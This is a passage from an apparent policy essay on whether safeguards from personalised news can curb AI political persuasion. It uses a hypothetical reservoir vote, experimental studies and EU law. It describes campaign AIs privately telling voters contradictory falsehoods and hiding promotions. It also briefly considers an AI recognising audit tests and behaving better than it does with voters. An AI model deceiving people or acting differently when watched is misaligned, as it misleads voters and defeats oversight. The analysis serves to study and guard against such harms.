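2. AI can personalise more finely than newspapers did, and finer personalisation divides people more.
3. AI persuasion will therefore divide the public further.

Researchers found little harm from personalised newspapers, so the reassuring argument is right on that point, but they tested limited personalisation. *Aftenposten* based only a fifth of each article's score on the reader's own interests, most publishers kept the top stories the same for everyone, and nobody measured common knowledge. The argument's weaker premise is that AI persuasion is the same kind of thing. A newspaper that moves a football story up the page gains if the reader opens it, whatever the reader then thinks, while a campaign gains only if the reader's opinion or behaviour changes. Experiments on software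 that chose articles to please readers therefore don't show what will happen when a campaign uses software to change their minds.

The alarmed argument is weakest in its opening claim about newspapers, because their personalised pages came too late to explain most of the decline in agreement about which issues matter. Finer personalisation also probably does not always divide people more. If a campaign found the ideal message for each of 1,000 residents and persuaded them all to vote No, they would agree more about the vote than before.

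### Published positions

In *AI-driven Personalization in Digital Media*, written for the British policy institute Chatham House, Ignatidou (2019) warned that mass personalisation had serious implications for societal resilience and political security. She treated newspapers and social media as parts of one trend. That makes sense for privacy, because both collect personal data, but less sense for the division of the public, because their records on that differ.

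Other researchers worry that AI will make people too similar. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that chatbots entrench users' existing beliefs, but also that chatbots' answers reduce the diversity of opinions and values among users. AI may therefore divide people on some subjects and make them more alike on others, depending on which effect is stronger.

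Kreiss (2017) sets out the sceptical case most fully in *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion*, which is about political advertising. He argues that there is little evidence of widespread harm from microtargeting and that campaigns find it very hard to change people's minds. They lack reliable data on persuadable voters, and a few public facts, such as party registration and turnout history, predict votes better than hundreds of other details. Campaigns therefore mostly target their own supporters, to get them to volunteer, donate and vote. Kreiss thinks critics are judging microtargeting against an idealised democracy in which citizens calmly weigh the general interest. But he worries that targeted messages can teach people to see opponents as dangerous and compromise as selling out.

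Part of his case is out of date. AI conversations have moved opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and a voter who explains an opinion to a chatbot supplies information that campaigns used to lack. But he may still be right that lasting persuasion is difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders and followed up with participants five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Conversations in the week before a vote are therefore a much greater concern than conversations months earlier.

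Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues (2018) argue in *Online Political Microtargeting* that microtargeting could match campaigns more closely to voters' concerns and increase participation. They consider its threats to democracy serious but easy to overstate.

### Three practices compared

Both arguments from precedent treat personalisation as a single practice that varies only in degree, but the table separates three practices that differ in kind.

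| | Editorial personalisation | Generative adaptation | Tailored persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies from person to person | Which articles appear, and in what order | The wording of a report and the facts it keeps | The reasons, the evidence and the course of the conversation |
| Aim | To get people to read, return and subscribe | To make a report easier or more appealing to read | To change an opinion or get someone to act |
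| Who is answerable | The editor and publisher | The publisher, even if nobody there has read the version | The campaign, if anyone can identify it |
| Is there a common source? | Yes, the article | Yes, the original report | Not necessarily |
| Can others see the text? | Yes, if they look for the article | They can see the original, but usually not each version | Usually only if the recipient shows them |
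| What the system learns from | Clicks, reading time and subscriptions | Readers' choices and ratings, if anything | Changes in opinion, replies, signatures or donations |
| Cost of one more version | Almost nothing, but a new article needs a reporter | Little to write, much more to check | Little to write, with less pressure to check |

The aim determines whether small effects add up. If a news recommender moves the opinions of 500 readers up two points and those of another 500 down two points, the average opinion doesn't change. If a campaign's AI moves all 1,000 readers two points in the same direction, the average moves two points. A recommender can also push people in one direction, as X's algorithm did, but a campaign does so on purpose.

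Developers have not reliably restricted which aims a campaign can use chatbots to promote. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues instructed four leading chatbots to argue for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college tuition and against a higher minimum wage. The chatbots complied in every conversation, although the first position is associated with the left and the second with the right.

The signal a system learns from affects what it is likely to produce. A system that learns from clicks will favour headlines that make people curious. One that learns from opinion change will repeat any claim that changes opinions, true or false, and people are bad at noticing which claims are false. In the contests with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Outside an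 experiment, however, a campaign rarely finds out how much someone's opinion has changed, so it would have to learn from rougher signs, such as a signature or a friendly reply.

Newspapers have editors who answer for mistakes. A journalist interviewed by Yu et al. described a colleague who had to leave her job after an AI-generated image appeared in a news report. It may be unfair to hold an editor responsible for a thousand personalised versions that nobody has time to read, but readers still know whom to complain to.

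People may not know whether a covert persuader is a person. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed the tactics of undisclosed AI agents in a discontinued field experiment and found that the agents built their arguments around the identity of the person they were addressing. The study concludes that we should be concerned with who appears to be speaking as well as who receives which message.

When a news report is simplified from a common source, readers can check their version against the original. An AI persuader may start with only an instruction to make someone vote No, so there may be no original to check. A newspaper also has a reason to pay for some checking because it has a reputation to protect, while an anonymous campaign has much less to lose.

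On most of these points, generative adaptation is more like editorial personalisation than persuasion. The newspaper's experience is therefore a fairly good guide to AI summaries and rewritten reports, but a poor guide to how a campaign will use AI. With summaries and rewritten reports, the effect on shared information will again depend on how much the versions differ and whether everyone still gets the main facts.

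The comparison does hold for persuasion in one respect, because once a page or message varies from person to person, nobody can assume that others have seen the same thing. Milano and colleagues call this epistemic fragmentation and distinguish it from a filter bubble. A person may see a wide variety of material, and so not be in a filter bubble, without knowing what other people see.

### A vote on a reservoir

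Suppose a district is voting on whether a water company may build a reservoir in a nearby valley. The local newspaper reports that the reservoir would flood two farms and add £30 a year to water bills. Half the water would go to a city and half would stay in the district, and the plan includes no new housing. A local farmer worries about dry summers, a local pensioner about bills, and a local villager about new houses.

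If the newspaper personalises its website, the article might come first on the farmer's page, fourth on the pensioner's and eleventh on the villager's. The villager may never scroll that far, but if all three open the article, they will read the same facts.

If a model rewrites the article for each resident, the farmer's version might explain where the water will go but leave out the bills. The pensioner's version might mention the £30 but leave out the city. The villager's version might mention only the flooded farms and the absence of new housing. Each version is true but incomplete, and all three residents can still read the original.

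Now suppose a campaign against the reservoir uses AI to send each resident private messages. It tells the farmer that every litre will go to the city, leaving none for the fields. It tells the villager that every litre will stay in the district to supply 5,000 new houses. It tells the pensioner, correctly, that bills will rise by £30. Each resident has a reason to vote No. The two claims about the water contradict each other and are both false, but nobody sees both of them.

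### Rebuttal, correction and accountability

The water company could easily answer either false claim if it knew about it. It could publish a leaflet explaining where the water will go, but it has no reason to think anyone is confused about this. It would also have to guess which of many claims to answer. In the contests with expert persuaders, an AI free to write at its own speed made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

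Privacy also removes an easy way to detect falsehoods. If both claims about the water appeared on one page, a reader could see that at least one was wrong without knowing anything about reservoirs. Someone who sees only one claim has to know the actual plan to tell whether it is false.

The people who receive a targeted message are often the least likely to object to it. Milano and her co-authors give the example of a car advertisement that uses a sexist stereotype and reaches only people who agree with the stereotype. The farmer may already suspect the city of taking the district's water, which would make the AI's claim sound plausible.

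A persuader can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that promoted certain products. When the chatbots hid the promotion, fewer than one in ten people could identify the promoted products. They persuaded people partly by playing down the alternatives. In the same way, the campaign's AI could avoid mentioning last summer's water shortage, and residents would have no false statement to complain about.

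A newspaper can print a correction where its mistake appeared. Correcting the claims about the reservoir would require knowing who heard which one, and only the campaign has that record. A general announcement that half the water will stay in the district might reach the pensioner, who already believed this, and miss the farmer. If the farmer does hear it and raises it with the AI, the AI can switch to another reason for voting No.

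Meanwhile, the campaign's spokesperson could give the right figures at every public meeting. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues warn that a party could present itself as a different one-issue party to different people. Voters and reporters could then hold it only to the positions it has taken in public.

Something similar happened with ordinary advertisements before the 2024 American presidential election. The Hill's *Super PAC hits Harris with contradictory ads on Israel* reported that Future Coalition PAC, a Republican-led group, ran advertisements in Michigan that presented Kamala Harris as a firm supporter of Israel. Michigan has many Arab American voters. In Pennsylvania, which has a significant Jewish population, the group's advertisements accused her of wanting to deny Israel weapons. The group's only funding was a $3 million donation from an organisation that doesn't have to name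 its donors.

Reporters were able to expose the contradiction because the messages were fixed and the targeting was crude, which let them compare the two versions. According to 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting*, data published by Snapchat showed how the group had aimed the advertisements at particular postcodes. If an AI had made the same two arguments in private conversations, Snapchat would have had no advertisements to list. Even before generative AI, *Messages, Micro-targeting, and New Media Technologies* argued that microtargeting made it harder for reporters to police deception and hold sponsors accountable.

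### Agreement without shared reasons

The reservoir campaign could lead residents to agree more on how to vote but less on why. Suppose 40% of residents initially opposed the reservoir, all because of the bills. The AI then persuades another 40% of residents to oppose it, half with the claim about the city and half with the claim about the houses.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Residents who will vote No | 40% | 80% |
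| Chance that two residents will vote the same way | 52% | 68% |
| Chance that two No voters have the same reason | 100% | about 38% |

After an 80% vote against its plan, the water company would probably want to know what to change. Promising to keep all the water in the district would satisfy the farmer but confirm the villager's fears, and promising to send it all to the city would do the opposite. The company can't tell from the vote what the voters want done with the water.

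Hillygus (2008), in *A Response to Working Hypothesis*, saw this problem in the 2004 American presidential election, when the Bush and Kerry campaigns took positions on at least 75 issues in direct mail. She argues that such campaigns make it hard to say what an election was about, so the winner can't convincingly claim public support for a particular policy. Voters who backed the winner for different reasons may also fall out once their candidate is governing.

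But people don't always need to agree on their reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses what Sunstein calls incompletely theorised agreements, in which people accept the outcome of a legal case without agreeing on the deeper principles behind it. Sunstein considers this valuable because people with different values have to live together and would probably never agree on a general theory. A pensioner who votes No because of the bills and a birdwatcher who votes No to protect the valley could have such an agreement, and each could accept that the other's reason is a real one.

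The farmer and the villager vote the same way but disagree about where the water will go, which is a question of fact. If they explained their votes to each other, at least one of them would have to reconsider. The pensioner and the birdwatcher could discuss their reasons and still vote the same way.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes democratic deliberation as involving giving reasons that we think others might endorse and remaining open to objections. A speaker at a public meeting has to find reasons that both the farmer and the villager can accept when they hear them together, while a private persuader only needs a reason that one person will accept.

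### When rivals use AI too

If the water company also uses AI, the effect depends partly on whom each side contacts. Suppose the company talks mainly to people in the town and its opponents talk mainly to people in the valley. The town may move towards Yes and the valley towards No, leaving the district more divided.

If both sides contact everyone, residents will at least hear opposing arguments. The farmer could ask the company's AI whether all the water is going to the city and receive a correction within seconds. This provides some of the rebuttal that would be missing if only one side contacted residents, but neither the villager nor anyone at the local newspaper hears it. The farmer also has to decide which of two private conversations to believe, without help from an engineer or a bookkeeper who has read both.

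It isn't a general rule that one persuader unites people and rivals divide them. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to examine a government that can pay to change public opinion. It needs majority support for its policies, but it may want a different policy later, when circumstances change. If *p* is the share of the public in favour of a policy and *p′* is the share after the government has intervened, the model predicts:

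**|*p′* − ½| ≤ |*p* − ½|**

The government will either leave opinion alone or move it closer to an even split, because large changes in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones. Suppose the cost is the square of the number of percentage points moved. A government that faces 80% support for the reservoir and suddenly needs to cancel it must move opinion by 30 points, at a cost of 900. If it had already moved opinion by 15 points, the remaining 15 would cost only 225, and the total would be 450. A government that may change its mind therefore benefits from an evenly divided public, which makes a later reversal less costly.

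Two rival parties that alternate in power have an additional incentive to shape opinion, because each wants to protect its policies from the other. Suppose each party values getting its way on a decision at 400. Neither would then pay to move opinion by more than 20 points for that decision alone, so a party could protect its policy by raising support above 70%. In this case, competition pushes the public towards agreement. If AI halved the cost of persuasion, each party would pay to move opinion by up to about 28 points, and support would have to exceed 78% for the policy to be safe. Kunievsky finds that, with two rivals, cheaper persuasion can either increase or reduce polarisation.

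The model leaves out reasons and has not been tested on real governments. It also assumes that a government knows exactly how many people support it, so it never secures more support than it needs. The campaign against the reservoir has only one vote to win and can't be sure of the count, so it will want the largest majority it can get.

Cheaper persuasion may also change who can compete. *The Truth About Microtargeting And Political Speech* (Baiocco, 2021) defends microtargeting because it lets challengers with little money find their supporters, while wealthy candidates can afford to advertise to everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suggest that persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots groups. But they add that even if both sides have the same AI, its developer gains power by deciding which positions it will argue for.

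### Canvassers and direct mail

Political persuasion was often private long before AI. A canvasser who visits a farmer and then a villager can give each a different reason to vote No, and neither will hear what the other was told. Lilleker, a political communication researcher at Bournemouth University, writes that political microtargeting was largely done through canvassing, with messages delivered in conversation.

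Direct mail also let campaigns say things they preferred not to say in public. Hillygus reports that fewer than 1% of television advertisements in the 2004 presidential election dealt with divisive issues such as abortion and gay marriage, compared with more than 25% of the direct mail from candidates and parties. Canvassing and direct mail are therefore closer precedents for AI persuasion than a personalised newspaper. This objection refutes the view that all political argument used to take place where everyone could see it.

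AI reduces the number of people who need to know what a campaign is doing. Suppose the reservoir campaign wanted to hold 20,000 conversations of 14 minutes each, the median length in the contests with expert persuaders. Human canvassers would need more than 1,500 three-hour shifts, not counting time between houses. If the campaign told them to make incompatible claims, hundreds of people would know, and some might refuse or talk to a reporter. With AI, a few people could write the instructions and run the operation.

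Deceiving people by direct mail carries a different risk, because the campaign has to settle on a text before posting it, and recipients can keep the leaflet, show it to a neighbour or give it to the other side. A campaign that sends ten versions has to defend all ten. An AI can write a new reply to every objection, so an opponent who obtains one conversation still doesn't know what the AI said in the next.

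AI may also be more persuasive than human canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it against 19 professionals from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. The AI changed opinions by 5.9 points more. However, the canvassers had to argue by text, and they might do better on a doorstep, where they are physically present and can see the other person's face.

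AI could leave better evidence than canvassers do, because a campaign's software can keep every word, while nobody normally records what a canvasser says at each door. Whether that helps the public depends on who can read the record.

### If tailoring adds so little

Another objection is that campaigns have little reason to behave like the one in the reservoir example. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving an AI information about a person added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. If that is true of real campaigns, the opponents of the reservoir could tell everybody about the £30 and not risk being caught in a contradiction.

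This is why the example shouldn't be treated as a forecast. A campaign that finds one strong, true argument may give the whole district a shared reason, even if it delivers the argument privately. But the example does show what AI would make easier, and a campaign might still try it where no single argument works for enough people.

The objection doesn't remove the problem of private rebuttal, because conversations differ even when the AI has no profile of anyone. Suppose an AI has 60 arguments against the reservoir and uses 12 of them in each conversation. If it chose them at random, two residents would hear only 2.4 arguments in common on average. In practice, it would probably favour the strongest arguments, which would increase the overlap, while answering each resident's objections would reduce it. The water company couldn't tell which arguments most people had heard.

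Experiments on tailoring mainly measure how far opinions move, so they can't show whether people changed their minds for the same reason or for incompatible ones. Researchers could find out by asking people afterwards why they changed their minds and comparing the answers, as the German diary researchers compared lists of issues.

People's reactions to AI campaigning may matter even when it fails to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) points out that if people consider it damaging to public discourse, its consequences may go well beyond its effect on attitudes. For example, a resident who learns that a campaign used AI might stop trusting messages from real neighbours.

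### Neighbours who compare notes

The farmer and the villager may meet in a shop and discover that they have heard opposite things about the water. Schudson's reply to Sunstein, that people have much more in common than the news they read, applies here too. People who live in the same district can compare what they know, even when each has been persuaded privately.

The neighbours have to discuss their reasons to find the contradiction, though, and agreement can make this less likely. If the farmer says, "I'm voting No," and the villager says, "So am I," they may leave it there. People who disagree are more likely to ask each other why. A campaign that persuades both neighbours may therefore prevent the argument that would have revealed the contradiction. Milano and her co-authors argue more broadly that epistemic fragmentation hinders informal deliberation among citizens.

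Residents can also share what an AI has told them. A text conversation is easier to pass on than a doorstep one, because anyone can take a screenshot. Suppose the campaign divides its three messages equally among recipients, and one in 1,000 recipients sends a screenshot to the local newspaper. If the campaign contacts 20,000 people, the newspaper will receive about 20 screenshots, which will almost certainly include both claims about the water. If it contacts only 300 undecided voters, the newspaper will probably receive none.

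A large campaign that sends contradictory messages would therefore run a serious risk of exposure, while a small one aimed at a close local vote might escape notice. Even the large campaign would be safe from exposure if residents had nowhere to send their screenshots. In a district whose newspaper has closed, 20 people might each have a screenshot without anyone comparing them.

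## Which safeguards from news personalisation would work for AI persuasion?

A newspaper that collects screenshots can expose a campaign's contradictory messages only after voters have received them. Publishers, platforms and lawmakers have safeguards that act earlier, but most of these depend on a text that several people can read, and a reply that an AI writes for one voter has only one reader. Some safeguards could still work if they applied to the campaign or its software instead of the text.

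### The same top stories for everyone

The simplest editorial safeguard is to reserve the top of the page for stories that every reader sees. The *Globe and Mail* does this with its top three stories. Gartry explains in *Personalised news* that this reflects the paper's role in setting the national agenda. The policy gives readers a common topic and, if they know about it, also supports common knowledge.

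One media manager whom Yu and colleagues interviewed suggested instead that one in five recommended items be a "wildcard" from outside the reader's usual interests. This would add variety, but it would create common ground only if everyone received the same wildcards.

Fixed slots only work if one organisation controls the page and people keep visiting it. There is also little direct evidence of how much they help. The German news site and *Aftenposten* kept their top stories the same for both groups in their experiments, so we can't tell from the results what would have happened without fixed slots.

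An AI campaigner has no front page, but a law could make it open every conversation with the same statement of its main claims. The water company would then at least know which claims to answer, though the AI could say something quite different in its second reply.

Giving voters a common text from outside the conversation may be more practical. Switzerland and California already send voters an official booklet with arguments for and against the proposals in a referendum. If the reservoir booklet explained that half the water would stay in the district, the farmer and the villager could both check what the AI had told them. But it couldn't address a claim that the campaign invented after the booklet was printed.

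### Limits on personalisation

*Aftenposten* limits the reader's own interests to a fifth of each article's score. This works because the rest of the score moves everyone's page towards the same stories. A conversation has no similar shared component, so even an AI instructed to be only 20% personal would have to answer whatever the farmer had just said.

Lawmakers could instead forbid campaigns from giving an AI a profile of each voter. That would protect privacy, but it probably wouldn't make the AI much less persuasive, since profiles added so little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The AI would also likely learn about the farmer's dry fields within a few minutes of conversation.

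### Public-value scores

A publisher can rank articles higher because they matter to the public. At Sweden's public radio broadcaster, journalists label their own stories for this purpose. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO asks its audience to rate the public value of what they have watched. Thousands of people a day do so in a mobile app, according to *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025), and NPO's recommender uses the ratings as a weight.

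NPO's audience rates only what it has chosen to watch. Meese and Herbertson therefore propose asking a representative sample of Australians to rate articles from a popular news site, including articles they would never have opened. People would rate how much each article interested them and how much it mattered to the public. Software would then estimate scores for other articles from their headlines, using features such as how often people look up the names in them on Wikipedia.

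Meese and Herbertson had not run the survey when they published the proposal, so it is unclear how accurate the estimates would be. They acknowledge that the Wikipedia measure favours celebrities and politicians. A headline about a council swimming pool contains no famous names, and the software might not distinguish it from a dozen less important stories about the council.

Public-value scoring depends on people being able to judge a text, and it works better when many people judge the same one. In a private conversation, the only person who can judge what the AI says is the person it is trying to persuade. That person may not notice a false claim, and might give top marks to an AI that lied to them.

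### A reviewed text to check against

When a model produces more versions of a report than anyone can read, Yu and colleagues recommend making each version traceable to a reviewed original and checking that it keeps the original's essential information. The check has to be a separate step, because telling a model to preserve the meaning isn't enough.

This safeguard would be easier than most to adapt because it needs an approved text but not a second reader. Suppose a law required campaigns to publish a list of the factual claims their AI may make. Software would compare each reply with the list and block any claim that wasn't on it. The reservoir campaign would have to list both of its false claims about the water before its AI could make them, and anyone could see that they contradict each other. The water company could answer them without reading any of the conversations.

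Yu and colleagues' checker disagreed with people on 8.7% of judgements. At that rate, the software would make about three errors in a conversation with 37 claims (37 × 0.087). This estimate is rough, because finding a claim on a list may be easier or harder than deciding whether a fact has survived a rewrite.

A list also wouldn't stop the AI from choosing which true claims each person hears. It could tell the pensioner about the £30 and never mention the city. An anonymous campaign would probably skip the check unless a regulator could inspect its software.

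### Ranking by approval from both sides

Social media platforms mostly promote posts that attract clicks, comments and likes, even if all the approval comes from one side. Bridging-based ranking instead promotes posts that people on opposing sides approve of. A simple version scores each post by the lower of the two sides' approval rates. Suppose 95% of valley residents and 25% of townspeople approve of one post about the reservoir, while 60% and 50% approve of another. The first has the higher average, but the second would rank higher because its lower rate is 50% rather than 25%.

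Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this and related methods during the 2024 American presidential election and its aftermath. They recruited 9,386 people to install a browser extension that could change the posts they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' ordinary rankings or to one of five alternatives.

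Across all five alternatives, an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. One part of the index, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other, narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. That would reverse roughly two and a half years of the gap's average increase in the United States.

Two of the alternatives had a statistically significant effect on their own. Adding news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings reduced the index by 0.044. Promoting constructive posts and demoting insulting or outraged ones reduced it by 0.042. The alternative closest to cross-group approval replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Its estimated effect was in the same direction but not significant.

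Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on knowledge of the news, even among people who saw the extra news. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. These rankings may help people dislike each other less, but the experiment gives no evidence that they restore shared facts.

A second experiment, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, measured beliefs more directly. Nearly 500 people reacted to short posts on political and social topics. The researchers used these reactions to build differently ranked feeds for about 1,000 others, who stated their beliefs before and after reading. Posts that attracted the most engagement seemed insightful to readers but tended to leave them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs. Bridging-based ranking increased agreement on some topics but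 not others. The researchers used a miniature platform, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people could leave a feed they found dull.

Both ranking methods need a supply of existing posts, and cross-group approval normally needs people from both sides to have reacted to the same ones. For a private reply, a model would have to predict those reactions. A developer could have its AI write a dozen replies and send the one that supporters and opponents of the reservoir would both be likely to consider fair. The claim that the city will take all the water would probably fail this test, because a supporter who knows the plan would reject it. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method to select the most persuasive reply. A campaign would have no reason to prefer a fair reply to a more persuasive one, so the developer would have to require campaigns to use the fair one.

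### What EU law covers

The European Union has rules for both recommenders and AI. The table lists the provisions that come closest to AI persuasion.

| Provision | Main requirement | Applied from |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations | February 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms and search engines must assess their risks each year, including risks to elections and media pluralism | August 2023 for the first companies |
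| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | August 2023 for the first companies |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Nobody may market or use AI for certain kinds of harmful manipulation | February 2025 |
| Political advertising regulation | Political advertisements must identify their sponsor, and campaigns may make only limited use of personal data online | October 2025 |
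| AI Act, Article 50 | People must be told when they are dealing with AI, and some AI-written text needs a label | August 2026 |

The Digital Services Act applies mainly to services that spread their users' material to the public. It generally doesn't cover a newspaper that personalises its own articles or a campaign whose AI sends a voter text messages. The Act also provides an option to turn off profiling, which Meese and Herbertson criticise as a binary choice between accepting a platform's personalisation and opting out. That option depends on there being a version without profiling. In a conversation, a voter who opted out of all personalisation would get only generic text, like that in a leaflet.

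Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, *Prohibited practices*). It can apply even if nobody intends to deceive, according to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the European Commission's guidelines. But the guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion", in which an AI appeals to reason and emotion while explaining its aims and how it works.

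The requirement of significant harm may be the larger obstacle. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. If the reservoir district were in the EU, a regulator could probably show that the AI had deceived the farmer, but would struggle to show that a mistaken No vote had caused any of these harms. The EU's July 2026 additions to Article 5 do not concern political persuasion. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that they were made to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

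The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 50 of the EU AI Act as requiring an AI agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A voter who knows which campaign sent the AI can ask the campaign's spokesperson whether a claim is true, but still doesn't know what the AI has told the neighbours. The duty also doesn't cover a reply that an AI drafts and a volunteer properly reviews and sends.

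Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text that someone publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission expects the reviewer to at least check the facts, and a check by another AI doesn't count. If an AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies. A newspaper therefore can't approve one report, let a model rewrite it for different audiences and publish the results without a label.

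But the label is required only if the text is "published", which the Commission takes to mean that a fairly large and indefinite number of people could read it. For example, the Commission does not count a chatbot's news summary that only the user can see. A version that a newspaper generates for one subscriber might not need the label for the same reason, in which case this part of the law would be weakest for the most personalised text.

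Developers must also put machine-readable marks in what their AI produces. Systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS adds in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time did not apply to the other disclosure duties. A mark can help someone recognise a leaked message as AI-written, but it doesn't show whether the message is true.

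The EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, have applied in full since 10 October 2025. Their definition of political advertising includes messages that a campaign pays to spread by any means, so they probably cover many AI conversations. A campaign that uses personal data to target people online must have collected the data from those people and obtained their explicit consent. It may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions. These limits could prevent the AI from having information about the farmer in advance, but they do much less about a false claim that the AI makes after the farmer has explained the problem.

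### Public archives of advertisements

An advertisement archive lets outsiders compare messages that different people received. Under Article 39 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must publish every advertisement they carry, along with who paid for it, the main criteria used to target it and how many people it reached. They must keep each entry for a year after the advertisement last ran. The political advertising regulation also provides for a European archive.

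Data of this kind helped reporters trace the contradictory advertisements about Kamala Harris. But an archive contains only what passes through the companies that keep it. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, both citing legal uncertainty about the new rules. Campaigns that bought them may turn to channels that leave no public record.

An archive is also designed for finished texts. A database could easily hold 20,000 conversations, and software could search them for contradictions. The harder problem is that each conversation includes the voter's words as well as the campaign's.

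### Public scrutiny and private conversations

A public archive of persuasive conversations would let the water company find both false claims and answer them. But it would also publish what people had told the AI, which might include the farmer's debts or the villager's rude remarks about the family next door. Removing names wouldn't be enough to hide their identities in a small district, where neighbours know who farms the lower field.

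The archive could publish only the AI's side of each conversation, since a campaign has a much weaker claim to privacy than the people it contacts. But the AI's replies often repeat what the voter said. A reply such as "You were right to worry about the loan on your tractor" reveals a farmer's loan even without the farmer's message. People who expected publication might also stop speaking frankly or refuse to talk to campaigns.

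Campaigns could publish their AI's instructions instead. This would reveal any order to tell farmers one thing and villagers another, without exposing anything about voters. But a campaign could tell the AI only to win No votes, and the AI could arrive at the contradictory claims by itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found that even an instruction to use facts and evidence can make a model less accurate. Training can also change how an AI persuades without any change to its instructions.

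Regulators or reporters could find such behaviour by testing the AI with simulated users. They could hold many conversations as an invented farmer, villager and pensioner, and compare what the AI claims to each. Timoneda's test of chatbots shows this is practical on a large scale. If an AI makes a particular false claim to 1% of farmers, 300 conversations with realistic simulated farmers would have about a 95% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

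That calculation depends on the simulated farmers behaving like real ones. A claim that the AI makes only to someone with a failing well won't appear in the tests if no simulated farmer has one. Testers also need access to the system the campaign is using, and the campaign could change it the next day. If the system could recognise the tests, it could answer them more carefully than it answers voters.

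Researchers could study real conversations by asking a sample of voters to share theirs. Stray and colleagues showed that people will agree to detailed monitoring. Their participants let the browser extension record 196 million items from their feeds. Volunteers may differ from other people, though. In that study, 62% were Democrats or leaned towards the party. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the final analysis's requirements to keep it for at least a week and complete a survey. The extension also recorded only what people saw on desktop computers.

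Sampling would also work better for large campaigns than for small ones. If one voter in 100 shared their conversations, researchers would have data from about 200 people in a campaign that contacted 20,000, but from about three in a campaign that contacted 300. With three people, it would be hard to publish findings without revealing whose conversations they were.

A developer whose model runs on its own computers could look for contradictions without publishing anyone's words, by using software to count the claims a campaign's AI makes and reporting the totals. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has explained how developers can analyse the use of their models for a related purpose, monitoring systemic risks. But the developer would be examining private political conversations, and the public would have to trust its account of them. A campaign could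 also avoid these checks by running an open model on its own laptop.
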